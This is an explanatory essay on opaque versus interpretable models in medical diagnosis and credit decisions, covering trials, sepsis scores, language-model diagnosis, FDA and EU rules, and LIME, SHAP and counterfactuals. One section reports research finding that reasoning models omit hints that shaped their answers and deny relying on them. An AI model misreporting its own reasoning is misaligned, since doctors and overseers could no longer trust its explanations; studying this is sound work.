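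About 82 women in the AI group had an interval cancer, compared with 93 in the standard group. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin, and it met that test. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more, so the trial did not establish the reduction reported in headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but finding harmless tumours at screening also raises that figure. The safest conclusion is that the hospitals did much less mammogram reading with no sign of harm, and may also have caught dangerous cancers earlier. Earlier detection is more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph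 nodes.

Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of ages, family histories and other characteristics, including those nobody has thought to record. Any difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must then come from how the hospitals read the mammograms. We can draw this conclusion without knowing how the network works. If the network had learned something as wrong as the asthma rule, and the error was common enough, women in the AI group would have had more interval cancers. A trial can reveal that kind of harm because it changes the care patients receive, which a test on stored records does not.

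### London's argument from medicine

London's 2019 defence of opaque models rests on the same reasoning. He builds it from four premises about medicine:

1. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the reason lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.
2. Convincing explanations are often wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, which remove as much of the breast tissue as possible, because they believed this would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of protection, and more of them developed the disease and died.
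3. Careful testing protects patients from such mistakes whether or not anyone can explain the result. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, despite the theories that led researchers to try them.
4. Doctors' own judgement is opaque. An experienced doctor who adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient draws on associations that colleagues cannot inspect and that she may not be able to put into words.

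London concludes that regulators should approve a model for a specific task once it has proved accurate at that task, preferably in a trial that compares it with current care and measures patient outcomes. He says they should also require checks after hospitals adopt it. If a simpler model is less accurate, using it will leave people undiagnosed, so he calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice".

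London agrees with Caruana that the asthma pattern predicted outcomes accurately and was dangerous only when used to decide who needed care, but he does not think a readable model removes the danger. Such a model may even increase the danger, because people who can see how each input affects the prediction are tempted to treat that input as a cause of the outcome.

The MASAI trial is close to what London asks for. The first Epic model is consistent with his argument, since his standard would have kept it out of hundreds of hospitals until someone had tested it properly. His comparison with drugs is the weaker part of his argument. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in Michigan and in Atlanta, but a sepsis score depends on when nurses enter vital signs, how quickly the laboratory returns a blood count and what kinds of patients the hospital admits. The two thresholds of 14 and 37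 show how much this matters. A trial of a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital than a drug trial would be.

### Explanations that reassure without informing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods of adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model's prediction for each patient cannot do what hospitals want from them. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area was important to the prediction but not which feature in that area mattered. The highlighted area may contain a shadow typical of pneumonia, the edge of the heart and a wire from a monitor. A radiologist who sees the lung highlighted naturally assumes that the prediction was based on the shadow, because she would have relied on it herself. The explanation then makes her more confident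 in the prediction without helping her tell whether it is a good one.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing, including external validation, and warn against making explanations a condition of using a model. Boris Babic and colleagues make a similar case in an article that HealthExec summarises in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They say post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding". The experiment in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model fits both arguments.

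Rudin makes much of the same criticism, but she wants developers to build interpretable models, whereas Ghassemi and colleagues want them to test the models they have. Interpretable models are much harder to build for mammograms and X-rays than for tabular data, so the case for relying on tests is stronger for these images.

Ghassemi does think explanations are useful away from the bedside. Developers and auditors should use them to look for flaws and biases in the system, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks. An auditor who looks at thousands of heat maps can notice a pattern that would be invisible in one.

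### What a good average can hide

Trials can miss failures that affect small groups of patients. Suppose the software in MASAI failed on a rare type of breast tissue found in 1 woman in 100. About 530 women in the AI group would have it, and normally about one of them would get an interval cancer. If the software doubled their risk, the trial would have recorded one more case, too few to distinguish from chance. The medical reference service epocrates notes that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities. But researchers can compare only the groups they think of, and only the large ones give clear answers.

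The Tufts results show how an overall figure can mislead about a large group of patients. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes many comparisons between an old patient with sepsis and a young one without it, which are easy to rank. At the threshold Tuttle and colleagues used, the model wrongly flagged 32 percent of sepsis-free patients over 69 and less than 1 percent of those under 34. A doctor on a geriatric ward would have good reason to think the model worse than advertised. Similarly, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC on individual scores was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill.

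A hospital's mix of patients also changes after a model is tested. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Within three weeks of each health system's first case, the share of patients who set off an alert each day had risen from 9 to 21 percent. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients because they had cancelled routine surgery, yet staff faced 43 percent more alerts. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after its nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the alerts may have been right, but the hospital could not have predicted the increase from any earlier test.

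Trials are also slow, and companies release new versions of their software before the trials finish. MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara, enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. Both versions gave it to about 45 percent of the interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but a clinic that installs it today is relying on a trial of a different model, and nobody can read the two networks to see what changed. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for each release would be impractical, so clinics have to rely on smaller checks like the Norwegian one.

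Image models can also learn shortcuts, which are clues that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two institutions. About 1 percent of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health showed pneumonia, compared with 34 percent of those from Mount Sinai in New York. A model that used only the institution to predict pneumonia would have reached an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined data. The network could identify the institution almost perfectly. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

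Heat maps showed that the network responded partly to markings printed on the X-rays, such as the word "portable". Staff add this word to pictures taken with portable machines, which they use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department. Relying on the markings would have improved the network's score in an ordinary test on held-out X-rays, because the markings were linked to illness there too. External validation revealed the loss of accuracy, and researchers then used heat maps to help explain it, which is how Ghassemi recommends using them.

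### Image models that people can partly follow

Some researchers have tried to build image models whose reasoning a radiologist can check. Mirai, a neural network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates from a mammogram a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. Jon Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues suspected that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which radiologists also look for. In 2024 they published AsymMirai, which works in three steps:

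1. It uses the early layers of Mirai to turn each region of the mammogram into a list of numbers.
2. It compares each region of one breast with the matching region of the other.
3. It bases the risk score on the place where the two differ most, and shows that place to the radiologist.

The team tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 women treated at Emory. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. The loss of 0.05 is far larger than the EBM's loss on credit data. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier hospital example, and a clinic accepts false alarms for 10 percent of healthy women, Mirai would flag about 55 of every 100 women who develop cancer within a year and AsymMirai about 44. London's objection to simpler models applies to this difference of 11 women, unless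 seeing the suspicious place helps radiologists catch enough errors to make up for it.

AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable. A radiologist can see which regions the model compared and dismiss a difference caused by a fold of skin or an old scar. But she cannot see why the network's numbers for the two regions differ, because nobody can follow the layers that produce them. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so asymmetry accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions, and the rest is unexplained.

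Prototype-based networks are designed to make image models understandable through examples. Bektaş and Gönen favour them for medicine because doctors often reason from past cases. During training, the network selects a small set of typical patches from real images, called prototypes. To classify a new image, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. A radiologist could see that a model classified a lump as suspicious mainly because its edge resembled the jagged edge of a known cancer. When Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, they tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, and its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. Mammograms are very different from bird photographs, so this figure is only a rough guide to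 how much accuracy the method would lose in medicine.

The similarity scores have the same weakness as AsymMirai's comparisons. The network may give two patches a high score because of their brightness or grain, while the radiologist assumes that it matched their shape. But there are few enough prototypes for a developer to look through them all before the model is used on patients. If one were the corner of an X-ray with the word "portable" on it, the developer could spot the fault as easily as the asthma rule.

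## Diagnosis by language models

A mammogram network produces one number in answer to one question, but a language model, a neural network that produces text, can question a patient, order tests and name a disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced an October study in *Science* of such a system, MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). On simulated patients, MAI-DxO was far more accurate than doctors. It is a black box because the networks it runs on are too large to follow and because OpenAI, which owns the best of them, keeps their weights secret.

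### How MAI-DxO questions a patient

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the simulation in an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises, which run as follows:

1. The system receives two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil.
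2. It can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis.
3. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the file doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was beside the point.
4. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would hardly change.

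In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and a fifth checks for inconsistencies.

One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a toxicology test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

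EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results from the *Science* study:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard (*New England Journal of Medicine*) | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The 36 percent is for doctors with textbooks and online references. Without them, doctors were right 22 percent of the time.

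Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying network. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases without the panel. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case. It raised GPT-5.5's score more, from 72 to almost 87 percent. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85 percent with or without the panel.

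### What simulated cases leave out

The doctors in the study were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would refer the hardest cases to specialists. They could not see or touch the patient, and the gatekeeper answered in tidy clinical language that few patients use. The emergency results suggest that these conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage, since real emergency departments do not misdiagnose half their patients. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that 5.7 percent of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, and emergency doctors' organisations disputed that figure as too high. The two figures measure different things, because the simulation counts an answer as correct only if it matches one final diagnosis. Still, the real gap between the system and a doctor at the bedside is probably much smaller than 33 points.

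The simulation seems sound. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight, and none of those gave away the diagnosis. The choice of patients is a bigger problem. None of the hard cases involved a healthy person or a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. The exercise also ends with the diagnosis, before any treatment.

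Another *Science* study, published in April 2026 by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, came closer to clinical practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients. The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, according to Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026). The comparison covered emergency room diagnoses.

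Beth Israel will also test MAI-DxO, starting with triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Patients who agree will talk to the system while receiving their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This will show how the system performs with real people, including those with nothing seriously wrong. Unlike the MASAI mammogram trial, the test will not show whether the system's advice improves patients' health, because the advice will not change their care.

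### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

A doctor using MAI-DxO can check which questions the system asked, which tests it ordered and what the results were, which gives her far more information than a risk of 9 percent. She may also be able to read the panel's debate, but a language model generated that text, and it can leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers call the match between a model's written reasoning and the real causes of its answer "faithfulness", which is fidelity applied to the model's own explanation.

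In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

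In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests lupus. The model could give that diagnosis because of the letter but justify it with blood results. The doctor would then think she had an independent second opinion, although the model had only repeated the one in the letter.

Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) applied similar tests to 12 later models with downloadable weights. Their working acknowledged between about 40 and 90 percent of the hints that had influenced them, depending on the model. By one count, the models mentioned hints in about 88 percent of their working but only 29 percent of their final answers. That difference matters because OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' working. Asking a model directly may not help either. In William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), models denied relying on hints they had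 demonstrably used.

Tests with planted hints may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and measured how often models gave the same answer to both with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this on 13 percent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. Written steps also tend to be more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without them. The panel improved GPT-5.5's results on hard cases by 15 points, which suggests that some of the panel's writing affects the answer, though it may omit other influences.

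A doctor can also use the model's reasoning without trusting that it shows how the model reached its answer. The sanitiser diagnosis rests on the patient's admission and a toxicology result, however the model generated the question. This is an advantage over a bare risk score, which gives her no argument to check. But checking the argument will not alert her to a disease missing from the model's output.

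### Looking inside the network

Researchers can sometimes trace the steps inside a language model that led to a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second, more readable network to imitate the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second network's units, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

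One of their prompts described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under her right ribs, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. The question was which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. The map showed features for her symptoms activating features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers altered the supposed cause and saw a different answer.

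The same research showed that a model's explanation of its own calculation can be false. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

These maps have serious limitations. The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, while a full diagnostic work-up runs to many pages. The imitation network also misses part of the original's calculations, so the referral letter could have had an influence even if the map has no feature for it.

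A newer approach is faster, but its answers also need checking. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to answer plain-English questions about another network's internal activity. The model could recover facts that researchers had trained into the other network, even though those facts appeared nowhere in the text that network was reading. But its answers are post-hoc explanations from a second black box, and they can be fluent but wrong. Both methods also require the network's weights, so a hospital that accesses GPT-5 through a paid interface cannot use either.

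### Language models that are easier to follow

Developers could instead build a language model to be understandable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and forced all but about one in 1,000 weights to zero, which removes most of the connections between units. The parts of the network that performed a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

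One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the matching quotation mark, single or double. In the sparse model, one unit detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later step copies that information to the end of the text, where the closing mark goes. A person can follow this whole path and test it by deleting the connections.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Those in the study were about as capable as language models from 2018, so nobody could use them to diagnose patients.

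Concept-based models give up less interpretability. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, passes its calculations through a layer of concepts before choosing each word. A reader can see how much each concept contributed, as with the terms of a GAM. About 33,000 of the concepts have labels from training, but the model also forms about 100,000 of its own, and someone has to work out what those mean. The layers that detect concepts remain opaque, as in AsymMirai.

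Guide Labs says Steerling has about 90 percent of the ability of existing models, but a modest loss on general tests could be large in diagnosis. Сизов reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller commercial model, reached almost 69 percent accuracy on Microsoft's hard cases with the panel's help, compared with almost 87 percent for GPT-5.5. Choosing the weaker model would mean about 18 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 such cases. Steerling would have to be tested on the same cases to show how it compares. Hospitals can already weigh the benefit of a readable model against a measured loss of accuracy on images and tabular data, but they have no readable model worth considering for diagnosis in free text.

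### The FDA's test of independent review

American law does not require diagnostic software to be interpretable, but it offers an exemption to software whose advice doctors can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) set out:

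- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the later version, and the FDA's web page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final. The guidance applies the same test to language models as to simple rules, according to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should give the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and point out what is unknown.

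"Basis" can therefore mean the medical grounds for a recommendation rather than the calculation that produced it. CURB65 passes under either meaning. A language model could plausibly pass under the first if it advised a doctor on a difficult but non-urgent outpatient case and cited findings and guidelines that she could look up. It would fail under the second, stricter meaning, because the experiments with hints show that the grounds a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

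MAI-DxO would have more trouble meeting the conditions in a waiting room. The FDA considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates when judging whether a clinician can really review the advice, according to another National Law Review article. A version that interpreted scans itself would fail the first condition, and one that advised patients directly would fail the third.

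Even doctors with time to check may not catch bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had trained in using AI. Those who received correct advice from a language model scored about 85 percent on written cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent, although they were free to ignore it.

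Software that fails the FDA's test is still legal, but its developer must treat it as a medical device, which usually means giving the agency evidence that it is safe and effective. Developers can therefore offer either advice that a doctor can check or, as London would prefer, evidence of reliability (though the FDA clears many devices without a clinical trial). This gives them an awkward incentive to build models that write convincing reasons, since they may then not have to prove that the diagnoses are right.

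### Transparency in health records

A second set of federal rules covers predictive tools, such as Epic's sepsis model, that come with certified electronic health records. Since January 2025, the records supplier has had to let users see 31 facts about each tool it provides, including the tool's purpose, the data behind it, how well it performed in testing and whether anyone validated it externally. The supplier must also assess risks such as unfairness and unreliability.

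The rules require disclosure about a model, which a developer can provide for a language model even if no one can follow the model's reasoning. Such disclosure would have helped hospitals in 2018, when they adopted Epic's first sepsis model without an independent test. For a product built on GPT-5, the entry on training data would depend on what OpenAI was willing to reveal. The rules also don't cover a tool that a hospital buys separately from another company, as it might buy MAI-DxO.

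In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to cut the burden of certification. Hospitals cannot rely on federal rules to get the information and would be wise to demand it in their contracts. European law, by contrast, gives some rights to people affected by a decision.

### Refusing a more accurate system

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 50 of them have a serious illness that is hard to identify. At the rates in Microsoft's emergency simulation, doctors would correctly diagnose about 24 of the 50, and MAI-DxO would correctly diagnose 40. Without the system, 16 more people would go without the right diagnosis. Even if the real advantage were only a tenth as large, a department with 100,000 visits a year would miss about 165 more diagnoses without it. These patients have a strong case against anyone who insists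 on an interpretable model.

The system could also harm the other 950 people. If it wrongly suspected serious disease in 5 percent of them, about 48 would face needless tests, some painful or risky. The 5 percent is hypothetical, and the real rate can't be estimated from the hard cases.

Errors would also be harder to correct than in a GAM. After a missed case of malaria, staff could read the transcript, see that the system never asked about travel and add an instruction to ask. But they would have to test it on many more patients to find out whether the same fault would cause it to miss other diseases, or whether the new instruction had made something else worse. The supplier may also replace the network, and an upgrade can make a hospital's results worse. Without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored about seven points lower on the hard cases than the older GPT-5.

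The danger of a wrong answer depends on what the doctor does with it. If the system suggests a disease she has overlooked, she can order a test, and a wrong suggestion usually leads only to an unnecessary test. If it rules a disease out and she sends the patient home, nobody checks, and she may discover the error only when the patient returns sicker. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to write down their own diagnosis first and then use the system to add possibilities. It should not let the system rule out diseases or discharge patients until a randomised trial has measured what happens to the people the system sends home.

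## A credit refusal in Austria and the right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked the company behind the check to explain the result. In February 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled in her case that people in her position have a right to an explanation they can understand. Lenders that use black-box models can partly meet this duty with post-hoc explanations, but different methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

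### CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet

The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments to other businesses. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about how it had scored her. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at her score.

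CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
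- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as a band of ages

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores that the company had produced with the same formula over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's account. There was good reason to doubt it, since the information the company had given CK showed that she had very good credit, yet the phone operator had refused her because of a bad assessment.

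### What the court required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much CK was entitled to know. The ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), rests on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and Article 22 lets them contest the decision. The judges reasoned that CK could not contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and intelligibly, even if its model was complicated.

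The judges held that a company cannot meet the duty merely by disclosing "a complex mathematical formula" or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. They did not forbid companies from also disclosing a formula. A lender that uses a points score as short as CURB65 could probably comply by showing the applicant her points and how they add up, but disclosing a neural network's weights would not help a lender comply.

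The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. They required the company to explain why the favourable result it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Even if CK never sees the formula, an official who has seen it can tell her whether the company's explanation is true. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where the court let the owner of COMPAS keep its formula secret.

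### European rights and their dates

Article 22 generally bars the fully automated decisions it covers. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Until 2023, a credit agency could argue that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender often did not know how the agency had calculated that number. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

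Two newer laws extend the right to an explanation:

| Law | Decisions covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Made solely by automated processing | May 25, 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit checks that involve automated processing | November 20, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk AI system | August 2, 2026, but probably without effect until December 2, 2027 |

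SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post on these laws, says that the credit directive also lets a refused borrower ask for human intervention and a review of the decision. These rights apply whenever automated processing is "involved", so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the model's output.

The AI Act is less clear. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives August 2, 2026 as the date it takes effect. But it covers only high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring of individuals. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define that category for such systems to December 2, 2027, so Article 86 probably can't be used before then. The regulation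 also exempts systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model for years without having to explain its decisions under the AI Act, but it would still have duties under the other two laws.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. An applicant therefore learns of her right without having to know the law, which is an advantage over the European system.

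The reasons can be very brief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to name the principal factors it actually scored and to describe them accurately. It says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, without saying that she had moved too recently.

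The CFPB (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. In 2023 it added that they could not tick a reason on its sample form if that reason was inaccurate. The bureau withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, but lenders no longer have the bureau's guidance on how it applies to complex models.

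The bureau changed Regulation B in July 2026. It left the notice duty largely unchanged but declared that the Act does not cover practices that look neutral yet disadvantage a protected group (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*). Two organisations sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The change matters for black boxes because people discover that a factor such as length of residence works against a whole group by comparing many decisions, not from an individual notice.

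Colorado is going further than the federal rules. From January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose that they used AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### One refusal explained in three ways

Lenders with black-box models usually produce their reasons with a post-hoc method. Three of the best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which an invented loan refusal can illustrate. Suppose that a lender's hidden model adds up a score as follows and approves anyone with 55 points or more:

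- 40 points to start, plus 1 for every €1,000 of annual income
- minus 4 for less than 12 months in the current job
- minus 16 for debts over €5,000
- minus a further 8 if both of those apply

A real black box would be far more complicated, but a short formula lets readers check each explanation. The applicant earns €32,000, owes €12,000 and has been in her job for 10 months. She scores 40 + 32 − 4 − 16 − 8 = 44, and the lender refuses her credit.

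**LIME**, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one applicant:

1. The software invents many applicants who resemble her.
2. It runs each of them through the model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to those who resemble her most.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, choosing the weights that minimise the total of closeness × (model's score − simple sum's score)².
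5. It reports those weights as the explanation.

Suppose the invented applicants have incomes within €3,000 of hers, debts within €2,000 and time in the job within a month. All of them owe more than €5,000 and have been in their jobs for less than a year, so only income changes their scores. LIME's explanation therefore shows one point for each €1,000 of income and no effect from debt or time in the job. A wider neighbourhood would have shown effects for both, and no single width is correct in general.

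**SHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides up the gap between the applicant's score and a typical one. It uses a method from game theory for sharing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a typical applicant earns €38,000, owes €3,000 and has been in the same job for five years, which gives a score of 78. The software switches the typical applicant's details to the real applicant's, one at a time, and records how far the score falls at each step. Income takes off 6 points whenever it is switched. The effects of debt and job length depend on which comes first, because of the extra penalty for having both:

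| | Debt | Time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt switched first | −16 | −12 |
| Job switched first | −24 | −4 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | −20 | −8 |

The three values, −20, −8 and −6, add up to the gap of 34 points. In practice, the software averages over many reference applicants. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software samples them or uses mathematical shortcuts.

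**Counterfactual explanations** identify the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them for automated decisions in a 2018 article. The software searches for the inputs closest to the applicant's that would have led to approval, and measures distance by dividing each change by how much that input usually varies. Suppose income usually varies by €10,000, debt by €5,000 and time in a job by 30 months. The applicant could have got the loan by earning €11,000 more (a distance of 1.1), owing €7,000 less (1.4) or having been in her job for two more months (0.07). The software selects the last, which would have raised her score to 56.

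LIME therefore points to her income, SHAP mainly to her debt and the counterfactual to her time in the job. All three are accurate about the model, but they are not equally useful to her. If the lender had recorded her starting date wrongly and she had actually been in the job for 14 months, the counterfactual would show that correcting the date should get her the loan, while the LIME explanation would suggest that the date was not worth correcting. Glenn Rodríguez needed the same kind of information as the counterfactual provides when he found the wrong entry on his COMPAS form.

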